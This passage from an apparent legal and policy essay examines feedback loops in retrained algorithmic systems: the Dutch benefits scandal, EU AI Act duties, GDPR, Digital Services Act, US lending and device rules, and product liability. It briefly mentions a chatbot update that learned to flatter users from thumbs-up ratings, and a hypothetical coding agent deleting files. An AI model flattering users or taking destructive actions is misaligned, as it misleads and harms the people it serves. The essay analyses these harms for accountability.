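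The caseworkers could easily have become a moral crumple zone, because formally they made every decision. They had some discretion, such as whether to telephone a parent before stopping a benefit. But they had not written the rules and could not see why an application had come to them.

This case shows little sign of the gap that Matthias describes. A letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, confirms that data analysts and enforcement staff chose the model's candidate features. The deputy ombudsman questioned the use of nationality in 2013 and concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Managers regularly reviewed how the model worked technically and what it yielded, but did not properly examine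 whom it selected until late 2019. Anyone with access to the monthly selections could have counted the single parents and foreign nationals among them, so the managers' ignorance was culpable.

### How much the feedback loop explains

In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) calls the scandal one of the most prominent examples of algorithmic discrimination. It is a much weaker example of harm from a feedback loop, although the conditions for one existed. If a parent failed to send a document, or the office lost it, a caseworker could reduce the benefit, and the case could then enter the training data as an incorrect application. The model would then have learned partly who had trouble with the office's paperwork. Caseworkers could also flag someone for "deviating treatment", which sent all of that person's later applications and changes to a manual check.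 This created a second loop that didn't depend on retraining.

But the training data also included some randomly chosen applications, which gave the model information about people it would not have selected. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, the weight on nationality fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. A runaway loop would have increased that weight. But this evidence is incomplete because other features, such as time in the country, could have taken over nationality's role. Staff removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018.

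Much of the harm happened without the model. Staff chose to use nationality before the first retraining. In a separate case, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of that nationality. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom the state later recognised about 5,500 as victims. Deman puts the number of affected parents at 35,000 or more, so the model selected at most about one in six of them.

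Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office itself, compared 1,200 applications the model had selected with 1,200 selected in other ways. It found no sign that caseworkers had treated the model's selections more harshly, although they had flagged more of those people for deviating treatment. In the childcare sample, excluding people chosen because they were known victims, the state had recognised as victims 146 of the 500 people selected by the model and 145 of the 500 selected by staff for high benefit payments. The office chose equal numbers of cases with each outcome, so these are not rates for all applicants, but they suggest that the harm depended little on how someone came to be checked.

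The study did not examine what would have happened to the same people if nobody had selected them. Many might never have been checked. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the applications that the model selected, so the model helped determine who would face the harsh rules. Retraining may have made that selection more or less skewed, but nobody has measured its effect. The laws, the strict enforcement and the decision to use nationality explain far more of the harm than any feedback loop that the evidence shows.

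### What later operators can no longer claim

Smith's doctor was to blame partly because the journal had described the danger. Once someone has published an account of a failure, later operators have a harder time claiming that they couldn't have foreseen it. How much harder depends on whether a careful person in their position would have found the account and whether their own system works in a similar way. Other chatbot companies have little excuse for trusting thumbs-up ratings blindly after OpenAI's account of its flattering update, but a hospital can learn very little from it about its sepsis alarm.

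Publication could also discourage honesty, since a company that describes its own failure will have no excuse if that failure happens again. Holding competitors to the same standard would reduce that disadvantage. A company that hides a failure it knows about deserves more blame than one that never noticed, because it also keeps others from learning about the danger.

The Dutch committee of inquiry warned that the underlying patterns were still in place and that more scandals could follow. A few months later, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). A Dutch state commission (Staatscommissie) wrote in its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), that profiling often affects the same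 groups repeatedly and that compensating victims can cost billions. The commission also objected to treating profiling as a purely technical choice, so Dutch officials who now leave that choice to engineers do so after being warned.

In November 2024 the Fortune article *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* reported that Amnesty International saw a risk of discrimination in the algorithms Denmark uses to detect benefit fraud. Danish officials can dispute whether their system discriminates, but after the Dutch scandal they can't plausibly say that the risk was unforeseeable.

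## What does the law require of systems that keep learning?

The Dutch benefits model ran for more than six years before its managers properly examined whom it selected. Some laws try to make companies and public bodies examine their systems sooner, by imposing duties that apply before anyone has sued. The most detailed of these laws, the EU's AI Act of 2024, explicitly mentions feedback loops.

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include software for listed purposes, such as credit scoring, recruitment and parts of policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

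### The duty to reduce feedback loops

Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. The European Commission's published text, *Article 15*, requires the provider to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations. The provider must also take suitable measures to address any such feedback loop that still arises. These duties do not directly bind a bank that buys its credit model, although the bank holds the repayment records that could reveal a loop.

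In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read this provision as covering only online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as data arrive. A lender whose staff refit the model every quarter and approve each version may therefore fall outside it, even though the feedback loop works the same way. Nolte and colleagues think Article 15(1) may cover loops in other systems, because it requires appropriate and consistent accuracy throughout a system's lifecycle.

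Article 10(2)(f) may suit quarterly retraining better. Deman notes that it requires providers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Because every refit needs a training set, each one arguably requires this examination. However, Deman objects that Article 10 is mainly designed to prevent bias before deployment and does little about bias that emerges afterwards.

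The phrase "as far as possible" can't be taken quite literally. A provider can always eliminate the loop by not retraining, or by retraining only on data from a holdout group, so a literal reading would forbid ordinary retraining. Nolte and colleagues point to other articles of the Act that soften the requirement. Providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some remaining risk if it is tolerable. A lender could therefore argue that some feedback is tolerable because retraining lets its model adjust to a recession. The Act doesn't specify how much feedback that argument can justify, or whether the cost of a holdout group counts. Deman reports that critics find "as far as possible" too vague to apply.

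The word "biased" is harder to apply because, as Deman points out, the Act never defines bias. The bank that wrongly refused everyone in group B would clearly have a problem under Article 15(4). But the earlier bank, whose interest rates doubled its default rate, made predictions that eventually matched the outcomes. A statistician would call them unbiased, and if the bank treated all its borrowers alike, they would not discriminate either. A duty that concerns biased outputs may therefore not cover the loop that did the damage. The accuracy requirement would not cover it, since retraining made the predictions better calibrated.

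Article 9 of the EU AI Act might cover a higher chance of default, since it requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a lawyer for the bank would probably dispute that default is a risk of that kind. General chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk list, so Article 15(4) would not have covered the OpenAI update that made its chatbot flatter users.

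### Changes that the provider planned

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For credit models and most police systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

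Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exemption, a system that learns might need a new assessment every time it changed. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A change outside those limits could create new risks and lose the exemption.

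The effect of the limits depends largely on how the provider writes them. Suppose the bank's plan lets each retraining raise the average predicted risk by up to ten percentage points, provided that the predictions become no less accurate. In the earlier example, the prediction rose from 20 to 30 percent, then to 35, 37.5 and so on. Every step would comply, and the default rate would still double. A plan that allowed a total rise of five points from the first version would have stopped the process at the first retraining. The Act doesn't specify which kind of limit to use. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a provider that wants to avoid later assessments has a reason to define it broadly.

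CERRE also describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants and periodically retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications. The retailer adds no new function or kind of data, but the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE treats this case as a grey area and recommends official lists of examples, with numerical thresholds where feasible. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

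Even a properly planned change to one system can cause harm through another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's model to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and that estimate sets the sensitivity of another vendor's alarm afterwards. Retraining the first model under an agreed plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarm may perform worse although nobody has altered it. The combination has changed, even though neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

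### Monitoring, and when a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and check that it still complies. Recital 155 describes this monitoring as key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. The monitoring should also cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant, which would include the hospital's chain of models.

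The article requires monitoring but no comparison group, and without one the bank at its stable point would look faultless. Deployers must also keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months, but the lender's audit plan described earlier needed two years of records for its main comparison. A provider that wants to trace slow drift would do well to agree on a longer period with its customers.

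Retraining can also transfer the provider's duties to a deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a bank buys a credit model and retrains it on its own repayment records. If the vendor planned for this retraining in its conformity assessment, the bank remains a deployer. If the vendor did not, and the retraining affects compliance, the bank becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations, including the duty to reduce feedback loops.

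The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, still requires it to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

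Article 25 works less well for AI agents. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a general-purpose agent that has access to a company's systems and starts working in a high-risk field, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. The article depends on a party having changed the agent's purpose, and in this case there may not be one.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include credit assessment and law enforcement, and the regulated products include medical devices. The EU delayed the requirements partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72,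 but that article concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not start until the new dates. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

Systems already in use get a further exemption. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those for private lenders have no such deadline.

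It is unclear whether a model that retrains itself changes its design. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which depends partly on what the provider planned in its initial assessment, but an exempt system never had such an assessment. A lender that introduced a self-retraining credit model in November 2027 could therefore argue, for years, that its model had learned a great deal but kept the same design. A court might well reject that argument after enough drift, but the text sets no clear threshold for doing so.

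### Police forecasts of people and places

One of the Act's rules on policing, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

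A system that assesses a person's risk of offending partly on other grounds is legal but high-risk, and if it keeps learning, its provider will have to reduce feedback loops. PredPol's software, however, predicted where crime would occur. The ban does not cover forecasts that concern only places, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses has no obvious entry for them, because its entries on predicting crime concern individuals.

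| System | Position under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model for individuals | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Prediction of a person's offending solely from profiling | Banned | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Assessment of a person's risk of offending that also uses other evidence | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Crime forecast for places only | Probably neither banned nor high-risk | – |
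| Medical alarm that needs outside approval as a device | High-risk | From 2 August 2028 |

The Act's only explicit rule on feedback loops probably doesn't apply to the kind of system described by the urn model of runaway policing, which sends patrols to places. A police force could bring such a system under the rules by adding data about individuals, but a map that uses only the type, place and time of past crimes can still send officers back to the same streets.

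Even for high-risk police systems, Recital 155 excludes the sensitive operational data of law enforcement agencies from the provider's monitoring. If a force regards its patrol logs as sensitive, the provider may lack the only record that could show whether a rise in recorded crime reflects more crime or more police.

### Who makes the decision when a bank relies on a score?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to credit scoring since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises them, or they are necessary for a contract. The person must also have safeguards, which normally include the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

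A score supplier could try to avoid this rule by arguing that it only calculates a number, and a lender by arguing that its own staff make the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A woman asked SCHUFA for details of the data behind her score after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

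The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain how the supplier calculated the score, and the supplier, which had not refused the loan, would have no duty to.

The judgment matters for drift because the supplier decides when to refit the score and what it should achieve. If the score helps to cause the defaults it predicts, as Duarte and Fonseca found for some American borrowers, the supplier can't disclaim the decision merely because a bank sent the letter. But the ruling gives rights to individual borrowers, who can contest their own scores and ask for an explanation, while a feedback loop shows up only when many borrowers are compared over time. The ruling also leaves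 room for dispute about how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act, by contrast, lets people demand an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems, but only from the deployer. Deman criticises this because the deployer may not understand a model that someone else built. Much the same problem led the Court to hold SCHUFA responsible.

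### What large platforms must assess

Recommender systems are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the largest ones come under the Digital Services Act, an EU law for online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the design of their recommender systems, at least once a year. These risks include harm to elections, public debate, children, and physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable measures against those risks, which can include testing and changing their algorithms.

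In one respect, these duties fit self-induced drift better than Article 15(4) does, because they concern effects on people, whether or not an output is biased. A feed that gradually made its users angrier could pose a systemic risk even if it predicted their clicks perfectly.

Their timing fits systems that keep learning less well. A company must make an additional assessment before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on the risks. A new ranking formula might qualify, but routine retraining of the same recommender probably wouldn't, so the company wouldn't have to assess most drift until the yearly assessment. Even then, it would have discovered the effect of the bedtime campaign on the short-video platform only if it had kept a control group, which Article 34 doesn't require.

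Article 37 also requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors check whether the company complies with the law, including whether it has assessed its risks properly. They don't have to run their own experiment on users.

Under Article 40, outside researchers can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. If a national regulator approves the request, the platform must provide access, subject to rules on security and trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. This could give researchers the logs and past test results that studies with bots and browser extensions can't obtain. But the article doesn't oblige platforms to randomise anything for researchers, so they may get excellent records of what happened with no comparison case. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers'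 access to public data.

Under Article 38, large platforms must also offer users at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The experiment on X suggests this remedy is limited, because people who switched to the chronological feed still followed accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

The 2026 amendment connects the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises AI systems built into these large platforms. Review of such systems starts with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

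### American rules for devices, banks and consumers

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its rules depend on what the system does, and those for medical software come closest to the EU's treatment of planned changes. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Its guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan needs one.

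The FDA reviews the plan before the device reaches patients, whereas an EU lender can assess its own planned changes. Outside review makes it harder to set convenient limits, but the reviewer still has to ask for the right test. If the plan called for testing each version on the hospital's latest records, the second model in the invented sepsis ward would pass, because its low estimate matched the outcomes of patients whom doctors had treated early. New test data from other hospitals with the same alarm would have the same problem. A useful plan would specify how the test accounts for treatment.

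American bank supervisors have long treated models as a source of risk to the bank. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to have qualified people, independent of a model's developers, challenge its assumptions. The agencies also asked banks to keep monitoring their models, compare them with alternative models, and back-test them by checking their forecasts against what later happened.

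Back-testing would have reassured the bank whose forecasts came true. The guidance's call for independent challenge was more useful here, because a critical reviewer with an older model for comparison might have asked why predicted defaults had doubled. But the guidance defined model risk in terms of incorrect or misused models and the losses they cause, so the reviewer had less reason to ask about a correct forecast that had harmed borrowers.

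Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI took a broader approach, requiring impact assessments and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Like the EU, it exempted changes that resulted from continued learning if the deployer had planned them in its first impact assessment and documented them. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

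The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the law no longer requires impact assessments, the documents on which the exemption for planned learning depended. The law also drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

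The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, and Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) adds that the date depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct a violation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

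One definition in the new law could still help borrowers. Skadden reports that an "adverse outcome", which triggers disclosure, includes a materially worse price as well as reduced access to a service. A borrower charged a higher rate on a loan because of a retrained model may therefore be entitled to an explanation. But the impact assessment is gone, so the lender no longer has to examine in advance whether such increases across all its customers could be increasing the defaults that the next version will learn from.

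## Who is liable when harm comes from later learning?

A regulator can fine a company or order it to change its system, but people who want compensation usually have to sue. They must generally show that they suffered a harm the law recognises, that a product was defective or someone was at fault, and that the defect or fault caused the harm. Under fault liability, which American lawyers call negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective kettle pays for the burns it causes, no matter how careful the maker was. A feedback loop makes both the defect and the causal link harder to prove.

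### Why a loop makes proof hard

In the hypothetical sepsis ward, every retrained model matched its own training data, so a patient looking for a faulty version will find only good accuracy reports. The fault was in the retraining procedure, which ignored the effect of treatment. Claimants will usually do better to challenge the procedure than any one version of the model.

To decide causation, courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. On the sepsis ward, 60 of every 100 patients fell ill without early treatment, and 15 would have fallen ill even with it. If the alarm stayed silent and a patient fell ill, there is a 75 percent chance (45 out of 60) that early treatment would have prevented the illness. That is normally enough in English and American civil courts, where claimants must show that their account is more likely true than not.

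The lender's customers are in a worse position. If 13 of every 100 default with retraining and 11 would have defaulted without it, the chance that retraining caused any particular default is 2 in 13, or 15 percent. The audit shows that retraining caused 8,000 defaults, but a borrower who sued with no other evidence would lose. A borrower whose interest rate rose sharply just before they defaulted would have a better case.

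### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the old law still governs earlier ones. Each member state must write the new rules into national law by that date. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

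The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version that went to the final vote, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product, and whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, as when a sepsis alarm stays silent. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. On this view, unpredictability, which Matthias thought made blame unfair, does not excuse the manufacturer.

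Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence would have helped the vendor of a model that was sound at launch but drifted later. The new directive keeps the defence, except for defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A vendor that retrains its alarm every quarter therefore can't use the defence by blaming later learning, and the directive's preamble explicitly mentions machine-learning algorithms. If a hospital retrains the alarm without the vendor's consent, the vendor has a stronger case for the defence. The hospital becomes liable as a manufacturer if the change is a substantial modification.

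Manufacturers still have another defence in most cases. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Researchers have already described the sepsis loop in print, so a vendor would find it hard to use this defence even if it had never read their work. Member states may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

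### Getting hold of the evidence

A patient cannot see the vendor's training data. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which, according to the preamble, can include new documents compiled from existing records. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume that the product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, including a rule that requires logs. Once the AI Act's duty to reduce feedback loops applies to a vendor's product, neglecting that duty may therefore make a later claim against the vendor easier to win.

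When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. According to the preamble, national courts often require a high degree of probability. A 75 percent chance could fall short of that standard but should count as likely. The borrower's 15 percent would meet neither standard.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions and must disclose only evidence it already has. A vendor that never kept a holdout group has no comparison to disclose, and compiling old records is not the same as running an experiment. The disclosure rule may even discourage voluntary audits, since a company that measures the harm from its own retraining creates evidence that the people it harmed could use against it.

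### When learning restarts the clock

Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, whatever they knew.

A substantial modification restarts the ten-year liability period because the law then treats the result as a new product. Under recital 40 of the new directive, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification. If a system released before 9 December 2026 is later substantially modified in this way, the new directive would probably apply to it from then on.

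However, the directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where one exists, and the AI Act's definition excludes changes the provider planned in its initial assessment. Suppose a hospital starts using an alarm in January 2027 and the vendor retrains it for years within planned limits. In March 2037, a version a few weeks old misses a case of sepsis. The planned retraining did not restart the ten-year period, which has already run out, so the patient has no claim under the directive. It seems odd to me that careful planning for change should protect a vendor from claims about a model it has just retrained. A court might resist that reading, but the text supports it.

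### Harms that fall outside

Article 6 limits compensation to death and injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and loss of data. The preamble adds that pure economic loss (lost money without injury or damaged property) and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

| Harm from a system that keeps learning | Does the directive cover this type of harm? |
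|---|---|
| Organ damage after a retrained alarm stays silent | Yes |
| A diagnosed mental illness caused by a chatbot or feed | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes |
| The same agent deletes a company's files | No |
| A loan price pushes a borrower into default | No |
| A bank wrongly refuses everyone in group B | No |
| Forecasts send police to stop the same residents repeatedly | No |
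| A feed shifts someone's political opinions | No |

The directive therefore leaves out harms in credit, where the field evidence of self-fulfilling predictions is best. The same limit applies to AI agents that handle money. JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the directive does not change that.

Borrowers can still sue under national law, which varies by country. French law in principle compensates any damage that someone's fault causes, including lost money. The main German rule protects life, health, property and similar rights, so a borrower who has only lost money needs another basis for a claim, such as a breach of the loan contract or of a law meant to protect people in their position. In either country, the borrower would have to show that the lender was careless and that the price caused the default. The GDPR, the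 EU's data protection law, also gives people a right to compensation for financial and other harm if a company breaks its rules. A lender could owe damages under it if its automated decisions lacked the required safeguards, but not merely because a lawful decision contributed to a feedback loop.

EU law on racial discrimination covers loans and other services. It applies even to a company's neutral-looking rules if they put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify them. Claimants don't have to prove intent, so the law can cover a feedback loop that nobody planned. Once they present facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that there was none. But poverty is not a protected characteristic, so a loan price that ruins poor borrowers of every origin equally is not discrimination under this law. Whether the law applies to police patrols is also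 disputed, so residents have to rely more on human rights law and national rules about public authorities.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). It would have eased claims under national fault law, so in some countries it could have helped people who had only lost money. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed that this fault influenced the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. A borrower whose price came from a drifting model usually can't prove this, so the proposal would have helped only with the easier part of the claim.

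Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but she overlooks the difference between fining a company and compensating its victims. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the debate now extends to harm that AI agents cause during testing, before a company has sold anything.

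### American claims over feed design

American product law comes mostly from state courts, which disagree about whether an online service is a product. Many of them judge a design by what was reasonable when the seller released the product, an awkward test for a feed that changes daily. Negligence law fits later learning better in one respect, because a jury can examine what the company did year after year, including after it saw signs of harm.

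In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reported in July that both companies had then appealed. California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the only or main one. The verdict shows that one person can persuade a jury of a link between a platform and an illness. It doesn't establish that retraining on her reactions made the platform more harmful, which a claim about design doesn't require.

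Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. Platforms argue that choosing which videos to show is part of publishing. Opponents reply that the choice is the company's own conduct. The US Supreme Court declined to settle the question in May 2023 (Johnson 2026, *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*), and federal appeals courts have since disagreed. In August 2024 the Third Circuit allowed a claim against TikTok for recommending a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise a mass murderer.

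Harm from a drifting recommender falls between these positions, since it comes both from videos other people made and from a ranking the system learned. Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to the protection because their own systems write the replies.

### Disparate impact in American lending

A lending policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed them from the regulation effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).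 Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but an unplanned feedback loop is unlikely to leave evidence of intent.

Congress has not changed the Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of it. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

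Mortgage applicants have another basis for a claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Some states also keep their own strict rules. In September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen enforcement.

Where such a claim is still possible, the feedback loop can give the lender a defence. A policy may survive if it has a legitimate business justification, and the obvious one is that it predicts default accurately. In the earlier example, retraining settled on different but accurate predictions for two equally risky borrowers because only one of them had savings. If one ethnic group has less in savings on average, its members will pay more and default more, and their defaults will appear to justify the higher price. To rebut this,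 the claimant needs evidence that the price caused part of the gap in defaults, which ordinary loan files don't contain.

### A German court on ranking as control

On 17 September 2026 the regional court in Frankfurt held Meta liable for fraudulent advertisements that unknown people had placed on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements used the logo of the financial site Finanzfluss and photographs of its founder without permission. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is normally not liable for illegal content that others post until it knows about the content. Meta lost that protection because the judges treated its advertising auction and feed ranking as control over the content, according to Rijo (2026), *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*. The court ordered Meta to stop the advertisements, pay compensation and disclose its earnings from them, as Anadolu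 Ajansı's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta’yı platformlarındaki "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu* reports.

Johnson, of the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects that an algorithm can rank an advertisement without anyone at the company knowing what the advertisement contains. If ranking counted as knowledge, a platform would in effect have to know about every illegal item on its service. She adds that the ruling punishes platforms instead of fraudsters, and that small businesses would suffer if platforms gave up targeted advertising.

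Johnson is right that ranking an item is different from knowing it is illegal. But that objection is weaker here, because Finanzfluss says it reported about 260 violations in August 2024 alone and that Meta took up to 62 days to remove them. A company also has control without knowing about each item, because it decides what its ranking rewards.

A platform that is liable for its ranking would find it harder to put all the blame on publishers who adapted to it, as publishers on Facebook did after 2018. But Finanzfluss could point to illegal advertisements, whereas most posts that add anger to a feed are lawful. A higher court may disagree with the Frankfurt court, although Johnson notes that the Frankfurt judges relied on a ruling from the EU's own court.

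### One silent alarm, three organisations

Suppose a German patient suffers kidney damage in 2029 because a sepsis alarm did not go off. The vendor retrains the alarm's model every quarter. A data company supplies patient records from many hospitals but leaves out treatment times, so the model can't distinguish patients who were treated from those who were not at risk. The hospital's nurses wait for the alarm before they call a doctor.

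| Party | Under the directive | Under fault law | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Liable as manufacturer if the alarm was defective | Liable if a careful engineer would have accounted for treatment | The patient would have fallen ill anyway |
| Hospital | Not liable as a mere user | Liable if staff should have noticed the missed cases | It reasonably relied on the vendor |
| Data company | Liable only if its records count as a defective component | Liable if it carelessly left out the times | It followed the vendor's instructions |

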